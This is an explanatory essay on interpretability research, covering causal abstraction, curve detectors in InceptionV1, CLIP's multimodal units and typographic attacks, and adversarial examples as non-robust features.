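We can measure simplicity by the number of bits needed to write a model down. Suppose researchers test a network on 1,000 inputs and M gives the wrong prediction for 10 of them. If the 10 have nothing in common, M* has to list them. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 inputs from 1,000, so the list takes

log₂(2.6 × 10²³) ≈ 78 bits

on top of what M needs. If the 10 failures are exactly the inputs in which the second pair is a square and a diamond, M* can state this as a rule. Picking one rule from an agreed list of 100 takes less than 7 bits.

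Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a reason to care about this difference. They hold that a system has structure to the extent that we can describe how it produces our observations in fewer bits than the observations themselves. A good explanation uses that structure. A list of 10 unrelated exceptions uses none, so it makes M* longer without helping us understand the network.

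That is a reasonable case for M, but it is weaker than it looks, because anyone who keeps M and wants to describe what the network did still has to record the 10 failures, which takes the same 78 bits. M* includes the list of failures in the model, while M leaves it outside as "errors", so the total length is the same. A defender of M can reply that an explanation isn't a complete record. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly note that a zip file is shorter than the original but doesn't obviously help anyone understand it.

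When the exceptions share a rule, simplicity favours M*, because 7 bits inside the model replace 78 outside it. The more systematic a confusion is, the less it counts as an error by this standard. This seems backwards in many cases. Someone who takes every square and diamond for a matching pair is clearly mistaken, however regular the mistake. Counting bits would make it almost impossible to recognise what Mendelovici calls reliable misrepresentation.

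The hand-built network has the same problem. Its formula gives a y above 0 exactly when the larger difference is more than 199 times the smaller one, so the rule "not alike if one difference is more than 199 times the other" describes its answers for all numbers, including (200, 0, 1, 0). This rule is hardly longer than M and has no exceptions. If the answer to (200, 0, 1, 0) is an error, it is because the task was to judge sameness, and has little to do with M being simpler.

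The number of bits also depends on the language of the description. Someone who often used the odd comparison in M* could give it a name, making M* as short as M. The standard theoretical measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces the data. As *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) explains, it is optimal only up to an additive constant, and it is unclear how to apply a similar measure to the function a network computes. The constant hardly matters for descriptions millions of bits long, but it could easily outweigh a difference of 7 bits. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which seeks short descriptions of the weights a language model uses, still describes a general measure of how simple its parts' computations are as an open problem.

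### New cases and later corrections

Researchers usually want to explain more than the inputs they have already tested. Suppose the 1,000 inputs are a sample from a much larger set. M*, which lists the 10 failures as exceptions, predicts no failures in the next 1,000 inputs, while M predicts about 10 more if the failures are treated as occasional errors. If the failures are scattered, M's prediction is better, and M* will soon need more exceptions.

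M can also apply to objects of a new kind. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a child who has done the task with shapes and faces and can tell an arrow pointing up from one pointing down. If the child uses M, we would expect the child to answer correctly for pairs of arrows, whereas a list of exceptions about squares and diamonds doesn't help us predict those answers. If the child fails, we learn that the internal state represented sameness only within a limited domain. They cite evidence from Huang and colleagues that this kind of prediction works for language models. Locating the causal variables behind a judgement, such as whether a price lies between two numbers, helped predict whether a model would still get it right when the question changed in an irrelevant way, such as giving the price in Turkish lira.

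But prediction, like simplicity, supports M only when the exceptions follow no pattern. If the network always confuses squares with diamonds, only M* predicts its next wrong answer. A researcher could use M* to predict this confusion and still call it a mistake, so the two models may serve different purposes.

The tendency to correct errors is a better reason in such cases. If the larger system treats wrong answers as errors and adjusts, M describes the ideal the network moves towards, as in Buckner's theory. Researchers could test this by training the network further with correct answers and checking whether it stops confusing squares with diamonds. They would also have to repeat the swaps, because training might leave the mistaken comparison in place and change a later layer to compensate for it. If M fits the comparison itself better than before, that supports the claim that the earlier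 state was a misrepresentation.

Even a perfectly regular confusion can count as an error for this reason. The reason also depends on where the corrections come from, since training on answers that follow M* would move the network towards M*. The hand-built network doesn't learn, so it has no tendency towards either model. The only standard left for such a network is its builder's purpose.

### When any model can be made to fit

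The dispute so far has been about which of two models to prefer, and it assumes that researchers can tell which models fit. In the 1980s and 1990s, the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle challenged this assumption. They argued that, on a loose enough account of computation, almost any physical object runs almost any program, because one can always invent a translation from the object's states to the program's. Causal abstraction was supposed to avoid this problem by also requiring that interventions on the object and on the program have matching effects.

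Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, showed that it doesn't, unless researchers restrict the translation. They proved that every model that solves a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it, under five conditions:

- the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text
- each layer keeps all the information about the input
- each layer has states that lead to every possible output
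- the network is large enough, and its layers suitably ordered, for the model's steps to fit into it
- the network gives the right answers.

Roughly, the translation can recover the input from a layer's activations, compute the model's output for that input, and choose activations that make the rest of the network produce that output. The translation therefore performs the computation that, under the theorem, counts as the network's.

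Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with a flexible non-linear translation. On the same-different task, M then fitted nearly perfectly in every layer, including the third, where rotations had failed. It also reached an interchange accuracy of over 80% on networks with random weights. They also used a language task. A model reads that two friends, Juana and Kristi, found a mango, and should then complete the sentence "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". A simple model of how to choose the name fitted language models with random weights perfectly, although these can't do the task. Geiger and colleagues had seen a milder form of the effect with rotations, which raised the accuracy on very large random networks but not on small ones.

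Geiger, Harding and Icard are somewhat reassured by how hard it was to find the strange translations that exist according to the theorem. The experiments only partly support this. The search succeeded for two of the three models of the same-different task. It failed for the model that just copies the first object and leaves everything else to the last step, and accuracy there stayed near 50%. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their translation was too small for that case.

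The theorem doesn't imply that M fits a network that gives wrong answers, since the model and the network must produce the same outputs. But without limits on the translation, swaps can't show whether a network misrepresents its input or misuses a correct representation. For the network that goes wrong on squares and diamonds, the last condition holds automatically if the "task" is defined as whatever the network actually computes. One model of this network misjudges the second pair and then combines the comparisons correctly. Another judges both pairs correctly but makes an exception in its last step, which also uses the second pair directly. Both models give the same outputs as the network, so both fit exactly if the other conditions hold.

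Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear translations, such as rotations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), for example, uses linear maps of limited size in its definition of a representation. One argument for this restriction is that later layers can easily read information in a linear form. However, some small networks store information in ways that no linear map captures, so researchers who use the restriction could miss real representations. Sutter and colleagues found that, during a language model's training, accuracy with linear translations followed the model's performance more closely than accuracy with non-linear ones did. They were inclined to take this as support for linear translations, but said they couldn't justify the inference formally.

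*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) does not train a translation, so no trained translation can perform the computation credited to the network. The method keeps some of the network's activations as they are, replaces the rest with simpler mechanisms and tests the result with swaps. However, it can only find models whose variables are already among the network's activations, and the same-different network shows that useful variables may not be among them.

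Researchers can also require a translation to work on inputs that weren't used to find it. In the language task, Sutter and colleagues trained the flexible translation on some names and tested it on others, and the accuracy was low. The strange translations are suspicious because they encode answers for particular inputs, so this is a good test. It isn't decisive, since the same kind of translation did work on new examples when the names were familiar.

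Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem's conclusion and deny that it does much harm. They ask readers to consider a second circuit for the same-different task:

D₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0
D₂ = 1 if the two pairs are alike, worked out from all four objects at once
C = D₂

No part of this circuit stores the comparison of the second pair, but we can recover it by checking whether D₁ = D₂. With that translation, M fits perfectly. To imitate a change of B₁ to 0, we must set D₁ to 0 and also rewire D₂ so that it indicates whether the second pair differs. In their view, the circuit does implement M in a minimal sense, because we can use M to work out how to control it. But M may still not explain the circuit well. A good explanation should help us predict what a system does with new inputs and after more learning, which it can do only if its variables correspond to states that the system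 itself uses.

This reply seems right about explanation, but it means that a claim of misrepresentation needs more than a successful swap. For the network that goes wrong on squares and diamonds, researchers could find a rotation using only other shapes, check it on still other shapes, and then apply it unchanged to the inputs the network gets wrong. If the second pair's state falls among those for matching objects, and acts as "same" when copied into other runs, the fault lies in the comparison and not in a later step. Whether to call it a fault would still depend on the choice between M and M*.

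## Curve detectors and weak activations

The comparisons in the same-different task have only two possible results, but most units in trained networks take a range of values. A unit may activate strongly for a few inputs and weakly for thousands of others that don't seem to fit its label. Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied this range in ten neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier. After months of work, they concluded that the neurons detect curves.

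Engineers trained InceptionV1 to sort photographs into categories, without labeling which photographs contained curves. The ten neurons are in a layer called mixed3b, and each responds to curves that face a particular way and have a radius of around 60 pixels. The network applies each neuron at every position on a grid over the image, so each activation depends on one small patch.

### The evidence for the label

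One method was to start with an image and repeatedly adjust its pixels to increase a single neuron's activation. This produced a curve every time, even when the team rewarded the method for producing varied images. This is causal evidence, because the method adds things to the image only if they activate the neuron more. But the method finds only the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly, and a neuron could also respond weakly to something quite different.

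The team therefore sorted patches of photographs by how strongly they activated neuron 379. The neuron adds up its inputs and outputs zero if the sum is negative, which it was 89% of the time. The strongest activations came from curves facing the right way, and weaker ones from curves that were too flat or slightly tilted. Sums near zero came mostly from straight lines and patches without arcs, and the most negative sums came from curves turned by more than 45 degrees. Cammarata also labelled over 800 images by hand without seeing the activations, and his labels matched them well. But many of the images that activated the neuron most strongly showed clocks, which contain curves, so sorting alone couldn't rule out that the neuron detected clocks.

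Drawings helped with this problem. Simple drawn curves raised activations to as much as 24 standard deviations above the average, and their colour and brightness made little difference. The neurons also responded somewhat to straight edges and angles, and more strongly as the team rounded the angles. However, barely visible changes to a drawn curve could move the activation by several standard deviations, so the neurons don't measure orientation or curvature precisely. Drawings also can't show how a neuron responds to everything else in photographs.

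As the team rotated photographs that activated one neuron, that neuron responded less and the neuron for the next orientation responded more. This suggests that the neurons detect rotated versions of the same thing, though the family had gaps at some orientations.

The weights show how the neurons detect curves. Each curve detector receives input from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. Those with a similar orientation have positive weights at positions along the arc, and those with the opposite orientation have negative weights there. *Curve Circuits* (2021) used this pattern to set the weights of a new network by hand, and its neurons responded to drawn curves much as the originals did. The pattern is therefore enough to detect curves, but the original neurons may also do other things. *Zoom In* acknowledges many smaller weights whose role the team didn't understand, and doesn't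 rule out a rare second cause of activation.

The weights also explain why weak activations are common. Suppose the arc passes through five positions. A simpler detector at each position can add 10 to the neuron's input, and the neuron subtracts 20 from the total. A complete curve produces an activation of 30. A straight edge that follows the arc at three positions produces an activation of 10, even though the mechanism is working correctly.

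### Errors, noise or weak evidence

Most of neuron 379's activations are weak, and many come from patches in which Cammarata found no curve. If we count activations, the neuron hardly looks like a curve detector. The team preferred to weight each activation by its size, as a rough estimate of its influence on later layers. For example, if 90 patches without curves each produce an activation of 20 and 10 patches with curves each produce 220, the curves account for a tenth of the activations but 55% of the total activation. The real figure for neuron 379 was also 55%, counting imperfect curves. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that made the neuron misfire.

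The remaining 45% still has to be explained. As evidence of labelling errors, the team made pictures of what had caused particular activations, and these often revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. But the pictures visualise the earlier neurons that contributed to the activation, and many of those are curve detectors themselves, so a picture could contain a curve even if the photograph didn't.

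Unexpected activations can also mean that the label is wrong. A neuron in the next layer seemed to detect upward-facing curves, but it also responded at two other angles. Photographs showed that it responded to the rims of cups and pans seen from the side and above, so "tilted circle" was a better label.

To call the remaining activations misfires is to assume that any activation, however weak, means "there is a curve here". They could also be noise, which represents nothing and has no systematic effect on later layers. Or they could be weak evidence of a curve, which later layers discount. Bayes' rule shows how weak such evidence can be:

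odds of a curve, given the activation = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the activation is when a patch contains a curve than when it doesn't. If 1 patch in 100 contains a curve, the odds of a curve before seeing the activation are 1 to 99.

| Activation | Likelihood ratio | Odds of a curve | Probability of a curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3 | 3 to 99 | about 3% |
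| Strong | 1,000 | 1,000 to 99 | about 91% |

About 97 of every 100 patches that produce the weak activation contain no curve. If later layers treat the activation as raising the probability of a curve from 1% to 3%, it doesn't misrepresent any of these patches. The strong activation isn't false in the 9% of cases without a curve either, as long as later layers treat it as raising the probability to 91%.

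The network can still be wrong. Suppose later layers treat the weak activation as a 30% chance of a curve when the true chance is 3%. They make this mistake on every patch that produces the activation, including those that contain a curve. The mistake is in how the network uses the activation in general, so checking a single patch for a curve can't reveal it.

### Where to draw the line

Researchers usually decide whether a unit is a detector by choosing an activation threshold and ignoring everything below it, so the result can depend on the threshold. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) examined a unit in AlexNet, an earlier image classifier. Previous researchers had called a unit an object detector if more than three quarters of the 60 images that activated it most strongly showed the same kind of object. This unit passed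 easily, with Monarch butterflies in 59 of its top 60 images. But those 59 were 5% of the 1,241 Monarchs in the set, and 72 Monarchs didn't activate the unit at all. When the team lowered the threshold to the level that best separated Monarchs from other images, about 99% of the images above it didn't show Monarchs.

We should expect both results from a graded signal for something rare. The team scored each threshold by the share of Monarchs above it minus the share of other images above it, and the best score was 0.82. So at least 82% of Monarchs and at most 18% of other images were above the lower threshold, which means a Monarch image was at least five times as likely as another image to be above it. But only about one image in 580 showed a Monarch, so a factor of five or six raises the probability that an image above the threshold shows one to only about 1%.

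Gale and colleagues conclude that the network has no object detectors in its hidden layers. That is reasonable if a detector has to separate Monarchs from other images by itself. But the false alarms are weaker evidence of error than they seem, because the team analysed only images that AlexNet had classified correctly. The unit activated above the lower threshold for tens of thousands of images without a Monarch, and the network still classified all of them correctly. Later layers must have reduced the signal's effect or outweighed it with other signals. Because the study excluded misclassified images, it also can't show how often the unit contributed to a wrong answer.

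The choice of activation threshold can change a neuron's label as well as its error rate. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) found that automated labelling methods assigned different concepts at different thresholds, and that the highest and lowest activations tended to receive different kinds of label. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) describe a neuron in the classifier ResNet-50 that responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activate it most would label it "snow" and might take its response to a dog on a lawn for an error. Oikarinen and Weng say that the neuron has two distinct roles. That seems likely, but photographs of some dogs may contain snow more often than other photographs do, and a dog would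 then also be weak evidence of snow.

Their solution is to describe a neuron by a weighted sum, such as

activation ≈ w₁ × P(snow) + w₂ × P(dog)

where each P is the probability that the image contains the concept. This fits the idea of graded evidence better than a single word does, and the weights come from the whole range of activations. But the formula describes what activates the neuron, not what later layers do with the result.

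### Measuring the response of later layers

Researchers would have to measure that response to tell errors, noise and weak evidence apart. The circle detectors in the layer after mixed3b are a good place to do so. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes how the network builds them by combining detectors for curves of different orientations at the right positions around a ring.

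The researchers would first use labelled photographs to find the likelihood ratio for each level of a curve detector's activation. They would then set the detector to each level, at a position where a circle would have a curve, and record the circle detector's response. To interpret that response, they could check how often photographs that normally produce it contain circles.

In the invented example, the weak activation triples the probability of a curve and the strong one multiplies it by about 91. If a circle always has a curve at that position, and the activation bears on circles only through the curve, the probability of a circle should rise by the same factors. If the later layer's response is close to this, it gives both activations the right weight. If the weak activation had nearly as much effect as the strong one, the later layer would be treating a slight sign of a curve as a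 definite curve, and it would be fair to call the false alarms errors. If weak activations had no effect, they would be noise to the circle detector. The researchers would need to check this with other curve detectors around the ring already active, because the circle detector also outputs zero below a cutoff. A weak activation that does nothing alone might still make a difference when added to several others.

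Existing measurements are coarser, but they are evidence against dismissing weak activations as noise. Oikarinen and Weng set each neuron in ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and measured how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image. On average, the 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for 1.5% of its total effect, and the top 10% accounted for 31%. In the first layer, the top 10% accounted for 12%, close to the 10% expected if every image mattered equally.

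The method limits what we can conclude from these results in two ways. Oikarinen and Weng ranked images by a neuron's average activation over the whole image, so a low-ranked image could still contain a small patch that activated the neuron strongly. They also added up the sizes of the neuron's effects on the prediction without separating helpful effects from harmful ones. A neuron that constantly made predictions worse could therefore produce the same figures as one whose weak activations improved them.

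*Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) comes closer to the right comparison by blocking one range of activations at a time. It concludes that networks use the whole range, but that the lowest activations matter less and can't be tied to any specific behaviour. A single unit may therefore produce noise at the bottom of its range and usable evidence above it.

### Missing curve detectors

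All these questions assume that a single neuron carries the representation. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, tested this by training a sparse autoencoder on the part of mixed3b where the curve detectors are concentrated. She then showed the network drawn curves, as the original team had. Some latents closely matched the known neurons, while others responded to curves at orientations that no single neuron covered. The network already had information about those curves in combinations of neurons.

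Gorton also looked at a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three latents, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. When she trained new autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity, the double latent weakened and the two single ones grew stronger. This suggests that the double latent was largely a product of the autoencoder. Sparse autoencoders can introduce other faults too. Gorton calls the work a "very early report" and offers examples rather than a systematic survey. Her training data also favoured large activations, so the results are less informative about weak ones.

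A curve detector may also activate weakly without a curve because it is part of a direction that represents something else. Suppose the network represents the edge of a furry object by a direction in which neuron 379 has a weight of 0.2. When the activation along that direction is 100, neuron 379 contributes 20. If later layers use the whole direction, this 20 is a small part of a signal about fur, rather than a mistake about curves or weak evidence of one. Researchers could look for such cases by measuring how many of the neuron's activations without a curve disappear once they subtract the contributions of other latents.

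The vehicle may also include neurons that a study leaves out. Gorton first assumed that each feature would stay within one of the layer's parallel branches. But in a later autoencoder trained on all the branches, many features spread across several. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, but even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the branch she had studied.

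Replacing neurons with single latents may not be enough, because orientation varies continuously. Gorton mentions evidence in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) that the curve features form a manifold, a continuous surface or loop in the space of activations. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) describes a dictionary made of small groups of directions, called blocks. A sparse autoencoder used a separate latent for each narrow range of orientations, but one block stayed active for all of them and represented orientation by position on a loop. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes a similar pattern for concepts such as years and days of the week, where each latent covers only a small region of the manifold and the manifold's shape is visible only in the whole group of latents.

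If later layers use the whole loop, a moderate activation can be part of an exact representation. Ten evenly spaced curve detectors would be 36 degrees apart, and a curve halfway between two of them, at 18 degrees, would activate both equally and neither fully. Each neuron alone is responding to a curve 18 degrees away from the one in its label, but together they indicate the orientation correctly. They would misrepresent it if they indicated 40 degrees instead. A patch with no curve has no correct position on the loop, so the strength of the block's activation would have to show whether there is a curve at all. A weak activation of the block could again be an error, noise or weak evidence.

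## Vision units fooled by written words and altered images

A curve detector responds to one kind of shape, but some units in later image models respond to things that look nothing alike. In 2005, neuroscientists described cells in the human brain that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found similar units in CLIP, a model OpenAI trained to match pictures from the internet with their captions. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of him and an image of the word "spider".

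Because CLIP responds to written words, it is easy to fool. It classified an apple as an iPod when the apple had a paper label with the word "iPod" stuck to it. The word was in the picture, so whether CLIP made a mistake depends on whether the activations behind its answer represent the device, the word, or a theme that covers both.

### Units that respond to a theme

CLIP consists of one network for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, and training makes the two lists similar when an image and a caption belong together. Goh and colleagues studied the last convolutional layer of the image network. Of 50 sampled units, they could interpret 76%, judged 18% polysemantic and could not interpret 6%. They based these judgements on the images and written words that activated each unit most, so the figures provide little evidence about weaker activations.

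Goh and colleagues examined the full range of activations for a few units. For one that they associated with Donald Trump, they sorted about 650 images by hand. More than 90% of the images that activated it above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. Pictures of people who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence, produced weaker activations. These activations could be weak evidence that Trump is in the picture, but the researchers prefer to think of the units as tracking topics. They worry that the term "concept neurons", which some neuroscientists use for certain brain cells, would encourage people to read too much into the artificial units.

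OpenAI reports that another of CLIP's units, a "finance" unit, responds to piggy banks and also to the string "$$$". The team got the model to classify a dog as a piggy bank by writing dollar signs over its picture. The unit misrepresented the picture if it represents an object, the piggy bank. But if it represents money as a topic, it responded correctly to the dollar signs, and the error came later, when something treated the topic as proof of a piggy bank.

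To measure how often such tricks work, the team printed a piece of text in eight fixed places on each of 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The text altered about 7 or 8% of the pixels.

| Text added | Intended wrong answer | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 36.4% |

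These success rates come from a linear probe trained on ImageNet's labels to classify images from CLIP's activations. Few of ImageNet's 1,000 classes have much to do with money, so the probe probably learned to answer "piggy bank" when a finance unit was active. The unit could therefore have responded correctly to every picture even though the probe misclassified more than a third of them. The success rates show that text strongly affects the activations, but not that any unit misrepresented anything.

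### What a concept requires

If the finance unit detects a topic, is its content the concept of money? Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, collects fairly modest requirements for concepts from philosophers who study animal minds. A concept must recombine with others. For example, a dog that treats a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, but a third dog only as a threat, seems to combine representations of individuals with representations of what they can be. A concept must also be usable when its object is absent, and it must belong to a small system of contrasts. The parrot Alex met this last requirement by saying whether objects he had never seen matched in colour or shape. Concepts can also change as their owner learns more, and they help explain how it succeeds in tasks such as inference.

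CLIP's units respond to the same subject in several formats, whereas a face detector in InceptionV1, the network with the curve detectors, hardly responds to drawn faces or to text. CLIP has far fewer emotion units than English has words for emotions, and Goh and colleagues found that it represents many emotions by adding units together. "Bored" is roughly "relaxed" plus "grumpy", and "jealous" is "success" plus "grumpy". To check this, they raised the activation of each emotion's most important unit on a blank image, and the model's score for the emotion word rose.

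But addition is a limited way to combine concepts. Suppose one unit responds equally to apples and the word "apple", and another responds equally to iPods and the word "iPod". An apple labeled "iPod" and an iPod labeled "apple" then produce the same total. Anyone who has both concepts can tell these scenes apart and draw different conclusions from them, since only the iPod plays music. So responding the same way across formats, which makes the Spider-Man unit look like a concept, can also erase a difference needed for inference. Other parts of CLIP may preserve that difference. Goh and colleagues found some units that respond to spelling, such as the ending "-ing", and these could help later layers tell a word from the thing it names.

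Boge proposes that networks have "functional concept proxies" instead of concepts. A proxy plays the same causal role as a concept in some tasks but not in others. In one of his examples, researchers switched off the units associated with trees in a network that generates pictures, and the trees disappeared from its pictures, much as they might if the network had lost a concept. But other units added greyish-violet smudges to its bedrooms, and Boge argues that a system with the concept of a bed wouldn't connect beds with smudges. This argument is weaker than he suggests, because a clumsy painter can know what a bed is and still leave smudges. The idea of a proxy does suit the finance unit, though. Its response to dollar signs helps the network match a picture with a caption about money, but leads to errors when the task is to name the object in the picture.

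### The case against single units

Freiesleben (2023) thinks networks probably learn some human concepts, but he doesn't think single units represent them. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, he says that to represent a concept, a unit must be active when the concept applies, and removing or changing the unit must remove or change the concept's role in the network's predictions.

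Much of his evidence comes from network dissection, a method that Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017. It compares the area of a picture in which a unit is most active with the area in which people have marked an object:

score = area in both / area in either

Freiesleben points out that even the best examples score only about 0.30, and that the researchers counted any unit scoring at least 0.04 as a detector. If both areas cover 100 pixels, they share 46 of them at a score of 0.30 and 8 at a score of 0.04. In one network, 37 units passed the test for "airplane". In a follow-up study, removing units reduced accuracy on the relevant class by only about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case.

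These numbers are a good reason not to trust a label just because a unit passed the test, but they don't show that single units never represent concepts. A unit that responds to dogs' heads overlaps only a small part of the area that whole dogs occupy, even if it finds every dog. The second condition is also too strict for a network that stores the same information many times. If 37 units represent airplanes, removing one may do little harm even though it represented airplanes too. Freiesleben expects that removing all 37 would also do little harm, but he infers this from the earlier removals, and the units can't compensate for each other once all of them are gone.

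CLIP provides better evidence for his view. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, studied a version of the model with a different design, a vision transformer. Removing one of its units reveals little, because many units carry the same information. The team instead calculated what each unit contributes to the final result through the later attention layers, which move information between parts of the image. Each unit's contribution mattered in fewer than 2% of images. They then searched for short descriptions that together matched each contribution, and found that most units combined several concepts, often unrelated ones. One unit matched stretch limousines, pinstriped suits and the folds in a bullmastiff's neck.

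Gandelsman and colleagues used these overlaps to fool CLIP by generating pictures containing things that happened to share units with the wrong answer. CLIP misclassified many of them. If a unit represents "limousine or folds in a dog's neck", its activation by a dog is correct. The error comes from later layers, which count the activation as evidence for "limousine" when other units provide too little evidence to outweigh it. The dollar signs may have worked in a similar way, although money and piggy banks are related, unlike limousines and dogs' necks.

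Sometimes the overlap itself may have begun as a mistake. Goh and colleagues found a unit that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. They suggest that such units could be left over from an early stage of training, when the network couldn't yet distinguish the words, though they don't rule out coincidence. If they are right, the unit at first responded to one word as if it were another, and that error became part of its content when later layers learned to use the unit for both.

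Freiesleben's conclusion is most convincing for concepts that have no unit. CLIP can often identify San Francisco in a photograph, but OpenAI's researchers found no San Francisco unit and no obvious combination of units, such as "California" plus "city". Most of the people CLIP recognises don't have their own unit either. The Spider-Man unit is a better candidate because it meets Freiesleben's first condition well, but a test of the second would have to remove both the unit and its backups.

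### Is "iPod" the wrong answer?

CLIP classified the apple without a trained probe, by choosing from a list of captions the one whose embedding was most similar to the image's. Rohin Shah, writing about the experiment in the Alignment Newsletter, warned against saying that CLIP "thinks" it is looking at an iPod. The captions used ImageNet's class names, so none described an apple with a label on it. A reader, Gwern Branwen, then pointed him to informal demonstrations in which better-worded captions made the effect much smaller.

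An invented example shows why the options matter so much. Suppose CLIP scores each caption by its similarity to the picture, and a caption's probability is proportional to e raised to that score.

| Caption | Score | Probability with two options | Probability with three options |
|---|---|---|---|
| a Granny Smith | 20 | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| an iPod | 25 | 99.3% | 4.7% |
| an apple with a label that says "iPod" | 28 | not offered | 95.2% |

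The activations and the first two scores are the same in both cases. A probability of 99.3% for "iPod" means only that it was a better match than "Granny Smith", and doesn't measure how well captions that weren't on the list would match.

Noever and Noever (2021), in *Reading Isn't Believing*, tried many such combinations. CLIP classified an apple with the word "bee" on it as a bee, with a probability of over 98%. It also answered "bee" when the word was "beetle", which was not one of the options, so it was choosing the available option closest to the word rather than just copying it. A small "bike" written on a picture of a Model T Ford made CLIP less certain without changing its answer, while a large "mountain bike" did change it. Noever and Noever sum up CLIP's behaviour as reading first and looking later. Their pictures are hand-picked, so they don't show how common each effect is, but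 the effect of text size suggests that CLIP weighs the word against the object.

The caption "an apple with a label that says iPod" could win just because it mentions both an apple and an iPod, so CLIP's results with the better captions don't establish that it understands the scene. Researchers could test this by adding the caption "an iPod with a label that says apple". If CLIP gave the correct caption a clearly higher score, it would have represented which was the object and which was the word. Equal scores would mean that it had detected both topics without representing how they were related.

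Responding to the label is probably right by the standard of CLIP's training. Captions on the internet often repeat words that appear in the picture, so a model that reads those words will match pictures and captions better. A unit that represents the topic of iPods is therefore not mistaken when it responds to the label. "iPod" is still the wrong answer when the researchers ask what the object is, but they introduced that question after training.

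People sometimes make a similar mistake in the Stroop test, where they see the word "red" in green letters and have to name the colour of the letters. They take longer than usual and make more errors. Someone who answers "red" has read the word correctly but hasn't named the colour. Goh and colleagues gave CLIP a version of this test, and it made a great many errors. They note that CLIP, unlike a person, can't take more time over the difficult cases.

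### Changes too small to see

Small changes to an image's pixels can override a written label in CLIP. In an experiment that the Alignment Newsletter also describes, Stanislav Fort used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. CLIP classified 87.37% of them correctly, and all of them once Fort added a sticker with the right class name to each picture. He then changed the pixels by amounts too small for people to notice, and CLIP's answers became wrong although the stickers were still there. A new sticker restored the right answer, another pixel change made it wrong again, and so on, with CLIP's answer always following the latest change.

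Researchers call images altered to fool a classifier adversarial examples. In the best-known case, a classifier labeled a panda a gibbon after researchers added a faint pattern that looks like noise. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of these patterns contain real information about the class. Classifiers learn to use any property of a picture that helps them predict the label, including properties that people don't notice. If they are right, a mistake that looks like a malfunction to a person, who would see nothing gibbon-like in the pattern, may be a response to real information. They call these unnoticed properties "non-robust features", but "cues" is clearer because the properties belong to the picture, not the network.

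Suppose there are two classes, with y = 1 for cats and y = −1 for dogs, and let f(x) measure how strongly a cue is present in picture x. The definitions are then

useful: average of y × f(x) > 0
robust: average of the lowest y × f(x + δ) > 0

where δ is any change small enough to count as invisible. Imagine a fine texture that averages 0.3 in cats and −0.3 in dogs, and suppose that an invisible change can shift it by 0.5. The texture is useful, because its first average is 0.3, but it isn't robust, because the worst change brings the average down to −0.2 and makes the texture point to the wrong animal. If the shape of the ears averages 0.8 and an invisible change can shift it by only 0.1, the second average is 0.7 and the shape is robust. A classifier that engineers train only for accuracy has a reason to use both.

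To show that such cues exist, Ilyas and colleagues invisibly altered each picture in a training set until an ordinary classifier put it in a different class. They then labeled the picture with that class, so a picture that any person would call a dog might now have the label "cat". They trained new classifiers on these pictures alone and tested them on normal pictures with the correct labels. They chose the new classes at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other, which gave all the dogs, for example, the same wrong label.

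| Training pictures | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on normal pictures from a restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The result for the fixed rule is more surprising, because a classifier that had learned from the visible shapes would have called every normal dog a cat and been wrong nearly every time. To do as well as it did, the actual classifier must have learned something from the invisible changes that also holds for normal pictures of cats.

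Two replies qualified this result. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that the alterations might also have made the robust cues slightly more like those of the new class. He trained a simple linear classifier on robust cues alone. Its accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 pictures was 23.5% after training on the set with random labels, but only 6.81%, which is below chance, after training on the set with the fixed rule. Robust cues could therefore explain part of the original result for random labels, but not the one for the fixed rule.

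In the other reply, Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that fooled one network but not others trained the same way. A classifier trained on these examples learned almost nothing about normal pictures. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such cases exist and say their results don't rule out other causes of adversarial examples.

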